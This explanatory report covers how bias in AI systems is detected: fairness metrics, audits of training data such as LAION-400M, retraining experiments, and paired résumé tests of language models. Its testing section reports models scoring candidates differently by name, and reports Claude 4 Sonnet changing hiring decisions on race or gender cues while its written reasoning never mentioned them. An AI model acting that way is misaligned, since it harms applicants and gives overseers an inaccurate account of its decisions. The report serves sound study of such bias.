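# Detecting bias in AI systems: audits of data and systems compared with analysis of documented cases

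## What is bias in an AI system, and how do people look for it?

Bias in an AI system is a systematic difference in how the system represents or treats groups of people, such as women and men. Employers use AI to sort job applications, and hospitals use it to choose patients for extra care. Police forces use it to match faces, and welfare offices use it to pick claims for investigation. Bias in one of these systems can affect who gets a job, who gets extra care and who is investigated.

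People look for bias in two main ways. They can audit a system by examining it or the data behind it, or they can collect public reports of alleged harm to people from AI systems and look for patterns. Auditing grew out of social science, and collecting reports grew out of aviation safety.

### Data, outputs and outcomes

The word "bias" has a neutral meaning and a moral one. Statisticians call an estimate biased when it tends to miss the true value in one direction, without implying blame. In *Fuck the Algorithm*, a philosophical paper on whether algorithms themselves can be biased, Stinson (2022) takes the distinction from Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum. In 1996 they distinguished the technical sense from "bias of moral import", by which they meant unfair discrimination. The definition used here falls between the two, because it requires a systematic difference between groups but leaves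 open whether the difference is unfair. For example, a screening programme that invites only women for mammograms treats the sexes differently for a good reason.

Suppose a supermarket chain receives more job applications than its managers can read. It buys a model, a program that finds statistical patterns in past examples and applies them to new ones. The past examples, here ten years of application forms, are the *training data*. Each form has a *label*, the answer the model learns to predict, which is either "hired" or "not hired". If managers passed over women for warehouse posts for most of those ten years, the data is biased before anyone builds a model, because women's forms are labelled "not hired" more often than those of men with the same experience.

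The model then scores new applicants. Women are a *protected group*, a group that discrimination law covers because of a characteristic such as sex or race. Even if the chain deletes the box for sex from every form, a *proxy* for sex, such as a gap for childcare or the name of a girls' school, can still give the model much the same information. If women get lower scores than equally experienced men, the outputs are biased.

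Outcomes are what happens to the applicants. A store manager who reads the shortlist and decides whom to hire may undo the bias in the scores by interviewing women far down the ranking, or may add bias by striking women from an even shortlist. Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders, in *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand...*, object that nearly all bias metrics stop at the model's outputs. They work with Eticas.ai, which develops software for broader audits, so they have a stake in the answer, but their example is hard to dismiss. An employer who hires 50 of 100 male candidates and 1 of 2 female candidates has hired only one woman, even though the hiring rates for both sexes are identical.

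Two cases of alphabetical sorting, neither involving AI, show that similarly lopsided outputs can lead to different outcomes. In 2020, Toronto-area school boards sorted children into online classes by surname, and then could not hire teachers fast enough. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. The first letter of a surname had become a proxy for ethnicity. Stinson calculated from US census data that 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had surnames starting with X, Y or Z, against 0.75% of white people. Stinson also once supervised an exam where alphabetical seating put about 80 students, all but one of them Asian, in the same hall. The sorting was as lopsided as in the online classes, but it disadvantaged nobody, because these students had the same lighting, paper and desks as everyone else.

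### Putting a number on the difference

Auditors measure bias in outputs by comparing groups. In the invented table below, the supermarket's model has screened 100 applicants from each of two groups. "Suited" means that the person would do the job well. We assume, for this example, that we know who is suited.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suited, shortlisted | 40 | 16 |
| Suited, not shortlisted | 10 | 4 |
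| Unsuited, shortlisted | 10 | 16 |
| Unsuited, not shortlisted | 40 | 64 |
| All applicants | 100 | 100 |

Four common measures follow from these counts.

| Measure | Definition | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Shortlisted people as a share of all applicants | 50/100 = 50% | 32/100 = 32% |
| Impact ratio | A group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group | 50/50 = 1.00 | 32/50 = 0.64 |
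| False positive rate | Share of unsuited people whom the model shortlists anyway | 10/50 = 20% | 16/80 = 20% |
| False discovery rate | Share of shortlisted people who are unsuited | 10/50 = 20% | 16/32 = 50% |

The model has the same false positive rate for both groups, but two other measures show a large difference between the same 200 people. The impact ratio is 0.64, and the false discovery rate is higher in group B, where half of the shortlisted people are unsuited, against a fifth in group A. The measures disagree because the model shortlists 80% of suited applicants and 20% of unsuited ones in both groups, but group B has fewer suited applicants.

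The chain also cannot correct one number without changing others. To raise group B's impact ratio to 0.8, it would have to shortlist eight more people from that group. Only four suited people in group B remain, so at least four of the eight would be unsuited, and the group's false positive rate would rise to 25%. Fairness measures conflict in this way in real systems too.

A false positive affects people differently depending on the setting. In the supermarket, the person gets an interview, while in a welfare fraud check, someone who did nothing wrong gets investigated.

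The measures also differ in what an auditor has to know. To calculate selection rates, an auditor needs only the applicants' groups and the model's decisions. For the false discovery rate, somebody must also follow up the people the model picked. The false positive rate is harder to calculate because it also depends on how the rejected applicants would have done, which the chain never found out. Galdon Clavell and colleagues assume that data from a system in use will usually lack both the true answers and the applicants' protected characteristics. Somebody also has to decide who counts as "suited". If the chain uses managers' ratings for this, and managers underrate group B, the error rates will reflect that bias.

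In US hiring, an impact ratio below 0.8 draws scrutiny under 1978 guidelines that apply to selection procedures in general. The relevant part, *Information on impact* (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, 2010), generally treats such a ratio as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can also count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers. For example, if an employer shortlists three of five applicants from one group and two of five from another, the ratio is 0.67, but the gap is only one person. In the invented table, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 18 points only about one time in a hundred.

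These guidelines may not last much longer. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that they are unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race, and OPM, the federal personnel office, has since removed references to them from its regulations. The EEOC has sent its own plan to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Even if the guidelines are rescinded, workers could still sue under the underlying statute over a hiring procedure that disadvantages one group more than others, and the employer would still have to justify the procedure, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026).

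New York City law requires the same comparison. Employers there may not use an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, requires the audit to calculate selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. The auditor then compares the rates to get an impact ratio, according to the law blog Byte Back.

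### From housing tests to algorithm audits

Economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the audit study in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a common later version, researchers write equivalent résumés, put a name such as Emily on some and Lakisha on others, and send them to real employers. Because the applicants are otherwise equal and the researchers choose at random which name each employer sees, a consistent gap in replies points to the name as the cause. Researchers have also sent trained testers to apply in person, but two people always differ in more than race or sex, which makes it harder to identify the cause of a gap.

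Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed using this method on internet platforms. Their opening example is SABRE, a flight reservation system that American Airlines ran for travel agents. Airline staff noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, and chose sorting criteria that put American's flights there. In 1984 regulators ordered reservation systems to disclose their sorting criteria to anyone who asked.

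Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would be enough for modern platforms. Nobody writes a line of code that says "discriminate by race". What a complicated program does depends on the data that go into it, and expert programmers had disagreed in public about what one published piece of the website Reddit's ranking code did. Reading the code was therefore only one of the five designs they described. Researchers could also:

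- ask users what they see, or collect their search results, though without any control over who sees what;
- send a platform repeated automated queries and record the answers;
- create "sock puppets", programs that pose as users who differ in a chosen trait;
- pay or recruit real people to do the same job.

They thought the last design the most promising, partly because automated accounts risked breaking US computer-misuse law as they read it in 2014.

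Algorithm audits usually lack the breadth of the housing studies, which tested many landlords to estimate how common discrimination was. No individual landlord mattered much in those studies, but an algorithm audit usually targets a single platform, because each platform needs its own testing software and a few companies dominate many online markets. Sandvig and colleagues likened such audits more to investigative reporting or a prosecutor's inquiry than to a representative survey.

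By 2021 there were enough audits of AI systems for a systematic literature review, *Problematic Machine Behavior*. That same year, Metaxa, Park and colleagues published *Auditing Algorithms*, which surveyed ways of studying such systems "from the outside in".

Today's audits fall into three kinds, depending on what the auditor can see. A *dataset audit* examines the training data. For the supermarket, that could mean comparing the share of women in the old forms with their share of the local population, checking whether men and women were labelled "hired" at different rates, and testing whether other entries on the form reveal an applicant's sex. In an *outside test*, the auditor submits matched applications and compares the scores, without access to the system's workings. In an *inside audit*, the chain gives the auditor access to its records, code, model or training data, so the auditor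 can work with real applicants and decisions.

### From air accidents to collections of AI failures

The second method, analyzing documented cases, is borrowed from aviation, which became much safer by studying its failures. Aviation databases record accidents, which involve substantial damage or loss of life, as well as less serious incidents. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), which introduced the AI Incident Database, gives the example of a cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew quickly puts it out but an accident if crew members are burned in the process. Near-misses are worth recording because they expose vulnerabilities in existing processes, as *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) notes.

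The database was also modeled on Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public list in computer security that gives each known software flaw its own identifier so that people in any industry can refer to the same flaw. The list held 141,076 entries when the 2020 paper appeared.

Several collections of AI failures have started since 2018. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) highlights two that are still active: the AI Incident Database, which Sean McGregor initiated, and AIAAIC. Both rely mainly on news and trade media. US law requires the aviation industry to report incidents and accidents, but no such general duty existed for AI when the AI Incident Database began. As its *Initial Collection Methodology* acknowledges, the database therefore covers "public incidents", those notorious enough for the popular or research press to pick up. To build the first collection, a research assistant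 drew keywords from an existing set of links and read through the top three pages of Google results, leaving out results that were hypothetical or academic, or that involved no real harm. This first collection could easily have excluded near-misses, which belong in aviation records.

### Four questions for any piece of evidence

An audit result or a reported case can be relevant to four different questions, and answering one may not answer the others.

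Asking whether a bias exists in the supermarket's system means asking whether women score lower than comparable men by more than chance would explain. The answer has to specify whether the bias is in the data, the outputs or the outcomes, because the exam that Stinson supervised had a lopsided output but no unequal outcome.

*How large is it?* In the invented table, the gap is zero for false positive rates and 30 percentage points for false discovery rates, so the size of a gap means little unless the measure is named.

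The *mechanism* of a bias is the chain of causes behind it, and people who agree that a bias exists often disagree about its mechanism. In 2020 an image-sharpening tool turned a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into an image of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, blamed training photographs that mostly showed white people. Stinson accepts that data can be at fault but argues that bias can also enter when people choose the problem, design the algorithm, or build or use the model. In the Toronto case, fixing the data would have meant changing children's surnames. The supermarket's gap could come from the old hiring decisions or from the choice to predict who got hired instead of who did the job well, and each cause would need a different fix.

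*Prevalence* is the share of systems, decisions or people that a bias affects, and these shares can differ widely. If one of ten screening tools on the market is biased, prevalence among tools is 10%, but that one tool may handle 90% of all applications. To calculate any of these shares, a researcher needs to know the *exposure*, which is the number of people, decisions or uses that the harm could have affected.

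## What can an audit of training data establish?

An auditor who has a model's training data can find out whether it is biased, and by how much, by counting, for example, how many of the people in a set of photographs are women, or how often the word "criminal" accompanies photographs of Black men. The auditor also has to test the model to learn whether the bias reaches its outputs. Finding out whether the data caused the bias in the outputs usually requires changing the data and training the model again.

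Even counting the people in each group is hard with web data. The supermarket's application forms had a box for sex, but large AI models learn mostly from text and images that developers collect from the web, where nobody has recorded each person's sex or ethnicity. Auditors of text can count words instead. Jesse Dodge and colleagues documented C4, a large collection of web text, in 2021. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) cites that work among several studies that found biases and stereotypes in such datasets.

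In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) counted words for men and words for women in two collections of training text. In the BabyLM corpus, 100 million words that include children's books and transcripts of adults talking to children, words for men made up 2.07% of the text and words for women 1.03%. In the text used to train BERT, a Google language model from 2018, the figures were 1.83% and 1.30%. An automatic classifier flagged 3.12% of the sentences in the BabyLM corpus as toxic, compared with 0.95% in BERT's training text. The BERT figures come from a reconstruction, because the original text is no longer available.

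Counting words in captions misses a lot in image datasets, since captions often leave out the sex or ethnicity of the person pictured. Earlier audits of LAION, a family of public datasets that pair web images with captions, mostly relied on the captions or on small subsets. Abeba Birhane and colleagues found significant hateful content in LAION captions in 2023, as Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues recount in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025). A year later, Birhane's group reported that larger datasets can strengthen stereotypes in models, such as labelling Black and Latino men as criminals. Girrbach and colleagues then labelled the people shown in the images across all of LAION-400M.

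### Labelling 200 million people

LAION-400M pairs about 400 million images with the alt text that web pages attach to them. Researchers have used it to train versions of CLIP, a type of model that scores how well an image and text match. The dataset consists of links, some of which had stopped working by September 2022, so the copy that Girrbach and colleagues collected that month held 376 million pairs, about 91% of the original.

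The team first ran an object detector, which drew 277 million boxes around people. One person checked 200 images and judged the boxes correct in 82.5% of them, while 10% had a box around something other than a person and 7.5% missed somebody. The team discarded every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels on smaller boxes no longer matched human ones reliably. That left 200 million boxes in 108 million images.

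The team then used three existing AI models to label the gender of the people in a sample of 3 million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. From the boxes on which the models agreed, the team picked 100,000 to train a smaller classifier, which labelled the remaining boxes. The classifier matched the three models' labels on 97.2% of test images. On two other datasets, which people had labelled, it scored 95% and 90%. The team attributes the lower score mostly to mistakes in that dataset's labels.

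For ethnicity, the team used seven categories that mix race, region and ethnicity: Black, East Asian, Latino, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Southeast Asian and White. To find examples of each, they searched the captions for related countries and terms, and kept the images that all three models put in the same category. A classifier trained on these images scored 87.4% on the test set.

Two people then labelled 648 images by hand. The team compared the ethnicity labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.638 between the people and the classifier, and 0.654 between the two people. If two people chose among eight labels and used each equally often, they would agree on one image in eight by chance, and a kappa of 0.65 would mean that they agreed on about seven images in ten.

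The classifier disagreed with people about as much as people disagreed with each other, which is as good as one could expect. The annotators often disagreed over who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and over which faces were East Asian or Southeast Asian. Because the agreement is only about appearance, the labels can support a claim about how the dataset portrays people who look Middle Eastern to others, but not a count of the Middle Eastern people in it.

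Gender caused fewer problems. The classifier and the annotators never confused men with women, but the classifier sometimes inferred a gender from clothing when the annotators chose "unclear".

### Who appears, and next to which words

About 42% of the bounding boxes show men and 35% show women. Only 17% of the images with people show both men and women. White people make up about 28% of the boxes, roughly four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. More than half of the boxes have no ethnicity label because they contained too little information for the classifier to assign one.

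Girrbach and colleagues then searched for captions containing any of 63 crime-related words. They compared each group's share of the images with these captions to its share of the dataset, leaving out images with unclear or mixed labels.

| Group | Change in share when the caption has a crime word |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
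| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

The table gives relative changes. If a group appeared in 2% of the labelled images, a 206% increase would mean it appeared in about 6% of the images with crime words. So the table does not show that most images with crime words are of Middle Eastern people, or that most images of Middle Eastern people come with crime words.

The captions also do not necessarily accuse the person pictured. The list includes "arrest", "prosecution" and "acquittal", so that person could be a police officer, a lawyer or a victim. It also includes "battery", as a crime against persons, which presumably matches some advertisements for car parts. The person's role may still have little effect on a model, because it learns from the pairing of the word with the face. The counts show that the pairing is lopsided, but not whether the cause is what news sites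 cover, which photographs they choose or how the classifier assigns its labels.

The captions also differed in tone. The team scored them with a tool that rates text from negative to positive, then left out the neutral ones. Of the remaining captions, 33% of those for men were negative, against 21% for women. Middle Eastern people had the highest share of negative captions of any ethnic group, at 40%. Other sentiment classifiers gave the same overall pattern, so the result does not depend on one tool's word list.

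A further analysis looked for themes in captions that an AI model had written for each person. Firearms and the military were among the strongest themes for Middle Eastern men, and beauty pageants and pregnancy for White women. This analysis is weaker evidence because some of the regional themes are built into the method. The team had used country names to find training examples for its ethnicity classifier, so the association it found between South Asian people and cricket and Bollywood is to be expected.

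### Does bias in the data predict bias in the model?

None of these counts involves a trained model. To connect the data to a model, Girrbach and colleagues scored about 2,600 words for people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", once for the data and once for the model. They used only words that appear at least 100 times in the dataset.

A word's data score is the percentage of images that show women, among images that show only men or only women and have the word in their captions. For example, if 30% of these images for "sailor" show women, its data score is 30%.

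The score for CLIP came from the model's own measure of how well a word matches an image. The team calculated how well "sailor" matched a set of images of women, on average, and how well it matched a set of images of men:

score = (average match with women − average match with men) ÷ standard deviation of all the matches

A positive score means that the model links the word more closely with women.

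They also tested Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written descriptions. They asked it for "A picture of a sailor" until they had 100 images of a single person whose gender was clear, or had made 500 attempts. The score is the share of kept images that show a woman.

The team then plotted each word's data score against its model score and drew the straight line that best fits the points. They reported R², which is 1 if every point lies on the line and 0 if the line predicts no better than the average.

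With the larger of two word lists, R² for CLIP was 0.57, 0.64 or 0.71, depending on which images the team used to represent men and women. LAION's own images gave the highest value. R² for two versions of Stable Diffusion was 0.64 and 0.63. The smaller list gave weaker fits, probably because it contains more general words, such as adjectives, that often describe things other than people.

The paper says that a linear fit predicts 60–70% of the gender bias in these models. This figure is R², the share of the variation between words that the line predicts, not the share of the bias that the data caused. An invented example with four words and four models shows the difference. The numbers are percentages of images that show women.

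| Word | Training data | Model that copies | Model that exaggerates | Model with fewer women throughout | Model that swaps two words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 80 | 80 | 95 | 60 | 80 |
| Teacher | 60 | 60 | 65 | 40 | 40 |
| Lawyer | 40 | 40 | 35 | 20 | 60 |
| Plumber | 20 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| R² | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

The exaggerating model and the model that shows fewer women for every word have both added bias, yet both have an R² of 1, because a straight line converts the data scores into the model scores without error. The swapping model is exactly as lopsided overall as the data, with the same four percentages in a different order, but its R² is only 0.64. An R² of 0.64 therefore does not mean that 64% of the bias comes from the data and 36% from elsewhere. For CLIP, the two scores are in different units, so nobody could tell from the chart whether the model copies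 the bias in the data or exaggerates it.

A good fit also doesn't prove that the model got its bias from this dataset. The Stable Diffusion models were trained on subsets of LAION-5B, a larger dataset related to LAION-400M. The team expected the two datasets to be similar, and the good fit suggests that they are. But it also means that counts from one dataset can predict the bias of a model trained on another, presumably because web pages share many of the same patterns. Stable Diffusion also processes prompts with a component taken from CLIP, and Seshadri and colleagues point out that the training data for that component is not public.

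The model results for ethnicity were inconclusive because too few captions pair these words with people who are not White. The audit's largest gap was in images with crime words, where the share of Middle Eastern people tripled, but there is therefore no matching result for the model.

### Do models exaggerate their data?

Because R² cannot distinguish copying from exaggeration, Seshadri and colleagues compared the percentages directly for 62 occupations, using Stable Diffusion and the LAION images it had learned from. They measured how far the share of women was from 50% in the generated images, then subtracted the corresponding distance in the training images. If 25% of training images of engineers show women but only 10% of generated ones do, the distances are 25 and 40 points, so the model appears to have amplified the bias by 15 points.

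On average, the apparent amplification was 12.57 points. This is puzzling because a model that learns to imitate its data has no obvious reason to exaggerate the imbalances in it. The captions explained much of the difference. Caption writers tend to mention gender when it is unusual for the job. In the training data, 68% of the images of female mechanics had a caption that mentioned gender, compared with 30% of the images of male mechanics. The prompts, such as "a photo of a mechanic", did not mention gender, so they resembled the captions without gender words. The images with those captions are more heavily male than the training images of mechanics as a whole.

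In the engineer example, women appear in 40% of the training images whose captions mention gender and in 10% of the others. Women also appeared in 10% of the images the model generated, which matches the training images whose captions, like the prompt, didn't mention gender. When the team compared generated images only with training images whose captions resembled the prompts, most of the amplification disappeared.

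| Training captions used in the comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| The captions themselves, used as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because many of those captions state the gender and the model only has to follow instructions. For captions that do not mention gender, the figure was 2.05 points. With prompts that began "A portrait photo of", amplification was still 8.72 points after both corrections, and nobody knows why that wording makes such a difference.

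Whichever explanation is right, someone who asks for a picture of an engineer still gets a woman only one time in ten. But the remedy depends on the cause. If the model exaggerates the bias in its data, developers should look at how it learns, but if it accurately reproduces one part of the data, they should look at that part.

The LAION-400M audit has the same problem. Girrbach and colleagues counted all captions that contain a given word, including captions that mention gender, but compared them with images generated from prompts that don't mention gender. Excluding the captions that mention gender, to match the prompts, might have changed the fit.

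### Changing the data and training again

Researchers can test more directly whether data causes bias by altering the data, training a new model on it and comparing that model with one trained on the original. This is expensive, so they rarely do it at scale. In the largest such effort on image models, *CLIP the Bias* (2024), Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained more than 150 models.

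Researchers removed about 10% of the training examples so that, in the remaining data, men and women appeared equally often and neither was linked with particular occupations. To measure the effect, they showed a model one photograph of a man and one of a woman and asked which was, for example, the nurse. They recorded how much more likely the model was to choose one gender, and took the largest gap for any occupation. In a comparison using a newer type of model, balancing reduced this gap from 38.8 to 29.9 points on one set of photographs, from 38.2 to 33.7 on a second and from 28.4 to 20.5 on a third. Instead of removing examples, developers can keep them all and weight some more heavily, as some have done with welfare records.

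Changing the data therefore reduced the bias, which is good evidence that the data had caused part of it. Between 72% and 88% of the gap remained, but some of that may also come from the data, because balancing removes only the links that somebody thought to list. In the paper's example, even if pilots in the data are equally often men and women, a cockpit looks like a machine, and the model may have learned elsewhere to associate machines with men. The team also tried to remove such indirect links by balancing a list of proxies such as "computer" and "briefcase". That helped the models stop favouring men in unrelated pictures, but in the main experiments it made the link between gender and occupation harder to remove, probably because the balancing method could not satisfy so many conditions at once.

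More recent experiments have used language models. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) used OLMo 2, whose developers have published its training text and copies of the model saved at many points in training. The team could therefore take an early copy, edit the text that came next and continue training. They found documents mentioning a profession about which the model was biased and swapped the pronouns, so that "he" became "she" in documents about mostly male jobs.

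The test sentences came in pairs, such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and the same sentence with "he". The model had to work out whom the pronoun referred to. Before the change, it got the stereotyped version right and the other version wrong. After the change, the gap between the two versions narrowed in both sizes of model, for both typically male and typically female jobs. The team also retrained the model on the unedited text several times, because even identical training runs gave slightly different results. The experiment demonstrates a cause of the bias, but it does not measure how biased the model is in general, because the team tested only sentences on which the model was already biased.

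Nadkarni and colleagues do not claim that pronouns near job titles are the only cause of stereotypes, and their related experiment suggests that direct pairings of words rarely are. To see how models learn facts, they removed every document that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", from one stretch of training. The model answered fewer questions correctly, but its accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points above a simple baseline. It had learned much of what it knew from other text, perhaps from earlier documents or through chains of related ones. If models learn stereotypes in the same way, counting which words appear together will miss part of the process.

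Any change to the data, whatever its content, could also reduce bias. Trhlik and colleagues tested for this with small language models that take about 30 hours to train on a graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT. In one experiment, they added a gender-flipped copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word, which made the corpus 59% larger. Bias fell clearly, but it fell only a little when they instead added the same number of randomly chosen duplicates. In another experiment, they deleted the toxic and hateful sentences, about 3% of the total, and bias fell more than when they deleted the same number of harmless ones.

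Trhlik and colleagues asked a larger AI model to rewrite the toxic sentences politely. Bias barely fell, a smaller drop than expected, possibly because the rewriting brought in biases from the larger model. All of these results come from tests that compare how likely a model rates different sentences. As the researchers acknowledge, such tests have only a limited connection to how a model treats people in a real task.

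An audit of training data alone cannot show how biased a particular model will be, because bias also depends on the model's design and training. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that models trained for longer on unbalanced data linked gender and occupation more strongly. *From Global to Local* (2025) draws on earlier evidence that bias in CLIP models varies with their design, amount of data and length of training.

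### Uncertain labels, later training and undisclosed data

Every count in the LAION-400M audit depends on the labels. Random mistakes by the classifier will usually make differences between groups look smaller than they are, while systematic mistakes can create differences that do not exist. For example, the classifier learned the label "Middle Eastern" from images whose captions mention related countries and terms. If many of those were news photographs, it may apply the label too readily to people in news photographs, which are also more likely to be accompanied by words about crime. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but an agreement of 0.638 does not rule it out. Girrbach and colleagues used only binary gender labels, so people who are neither men nor women do not appear in the results. They argue that asking people how they identify would be better, which is possible for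 a new collection of photographs but hardly for 200 million boxes from the web.

A model may also be trained on more data after the data that an auditor examines. When Alabdulmohsin and colleagues switched from unbalanced to balanced data for only the last 10% of training, the model's general preference for men or women shifted heavily towards what the new data would produce. The link between gender and occupation changed more slowly, in proportion to the time spent on each kind of data. Developers now train language models in several further stages after the initial training on web text, so an audit of the web text covers only part of what shaped the finished model. Bias can also enter through a badly chosen label, even if every group is well represented.

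The greatest obstacle is that most developers do not let outsiders see their data. LAION-400M, OLMo 2 and the BabyLM corpus feature in this research largely because they are public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main models, and found that training data was among the subjects they were most secretive about. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. These averages are not strictly comparable, because the index changed many of its criteria and added companies, but Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. IBM scored 95, so secrecy is partly a choice.

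Two laws now require some disclosure of training data. One is the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and enforcement is due to start on 2 August 2026. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for these summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers, and a similar document from Microsoft that left out whole sections.

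California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop generative AI systems. The law does not define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (*California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*). OpenAI and Anthropic have published documents in response. These describe the data in broad terms without naming specific datasets, according to PYMNTS (*AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute*, 2026). The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects other developers to follow their example.

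Even a complete summary would not be enough for an audit like Girrbach and colleagues'. Developers use the European template to report where their data came from, for instance whether they scraped websites or used customers' data. Blankvoort and colleagues gave their highest marks to a Swiss project that filled in every field. An auditor could learn from such a form that a model was trained on web pages, but would need the pages themselves to count who appears in them and next to which words.

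## What can testing a system from outside establish?

Auditors don't need access to a system's training data to test it from outside, so they can test many models whose developers keep that data secret. A good test can establish whether a system's outputs are biased under the test conditions, and by how much. It reveals much less about the cause, and almost nothing about how many real people the bias affects.

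### How a paired test works

In a paired test, the auditor submits two inputs that are identical except for a signal of group membership. At the supermarket, the same application for a warehouse job could go in once from Anna Reed and once from Mark Reed. If the model gives Mark 70 points and Anna 66, the difference for this pair is 4 points. The auditor repeats this with many applications and many names, then averages:

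estimated effect = average of (score with a man's name − score with a woman's name)

In résumé experiments on human employers, each résumé usually goes out under only one name, because an employer would notice a duplicate. Assigning the names at random balances strong and weak résumés between the groups, but only on average. If a model handles each request separately, an auditor can submit the same application under both names without one submission affecting the other, which eliminates differences between applicants. Randomization still matters for the choice of names and, if the model compares several candidates, for their order.

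In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) report that part of their test lacked this balance. After they reworded the instructions, Black candidates seemed to score 0.32 points lower on a scale of 1 to 5, but the Black names in that part of the test happened to be on weaker applications. On the same applications, the rewording made a difference of only 0.01 points.

A paired test measures the effect of a signal, such as a name. That effect may not be the same as the effect of race or sex, because a name can also suggest someone's age, income or citizenship.

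The test can also miss bias that enters through other parts of an application. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that deletes names before scoring. It would pass a test that varies only names, but could still mark people down for details that are more common in one group. When the researchers removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from real applications, a simple statistical model could still predict race and gender quite accurately from the rest.

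The test also does not show where in training the effect arose. A model that learned to prefer Mark from web text could give exactly the same scores as one that learned it from later feedback. Asking the model for its reasons does not reliably explain its decisions either. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the signal of race or gender changed. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

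### How many trials are enough?

Suppose an auditor wants to tell a selection rate of 50% from one of 52%. By convention, the auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference that does exist. These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for independent trials:

trials per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.52 × 0.48) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 9,800

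The auditor therefore needs about 19,600 trials across the two groups. Detecting a one-point gap takes about four times as many, because the formula squares the gap.

Testing candidates in pairs reduces the sample size needed to detect a gap in acceptance rates, because only pairs with different decisions carry information about the gap. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, 24,024 pairs of candidates, each with one distinctively White name and one distinctively Black name. The model made different decisions in 1,396 pairs (5.8%), accepting only the White candidate in 953 and only the Black candidate in 443. The gap was therefore (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. If 5.8% of pairs receive different decisions, about 1,100 pairs are enough to detect a gap of two percentage points.

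In the same counts, changing the name changed the decision of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total, but most of these changes cancelled out, so the average gap was 3 points in favour of Black names. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in nearly a million AI-written résumé summaries. Changing the name barely affected the facts in a summary but sometimes changed the sentence that judged the candidate's fit. When another model made hiring decisions from the summaries, the changes went in both directions, so an audit that only compares group averages might miss them.

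A large number of requests can make a test look more thorough than it is. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests, but the hiring requests used only 12 basic profiles, so the results may not apply to other résumés. In a very large sample, even trivial differences can also be statistically significant. The names changed the average length of the summaries by less than one word, but the difference was still significant by the usual test.

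### What audits of résumé screening have found

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar the texts are. They put names on résumés, compared the résumés with job descriptions and selected the 10% that matched best. They did this for nine occupations with each model, for a total of 27 tests.

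Gaebler and colleagues asked models of the kind behind chatbots to rate real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders. Karvonen and Marks told models not to discriminate and asked them whether to interview each candidate. They then made the prompts more realistic by adding details about the employer.

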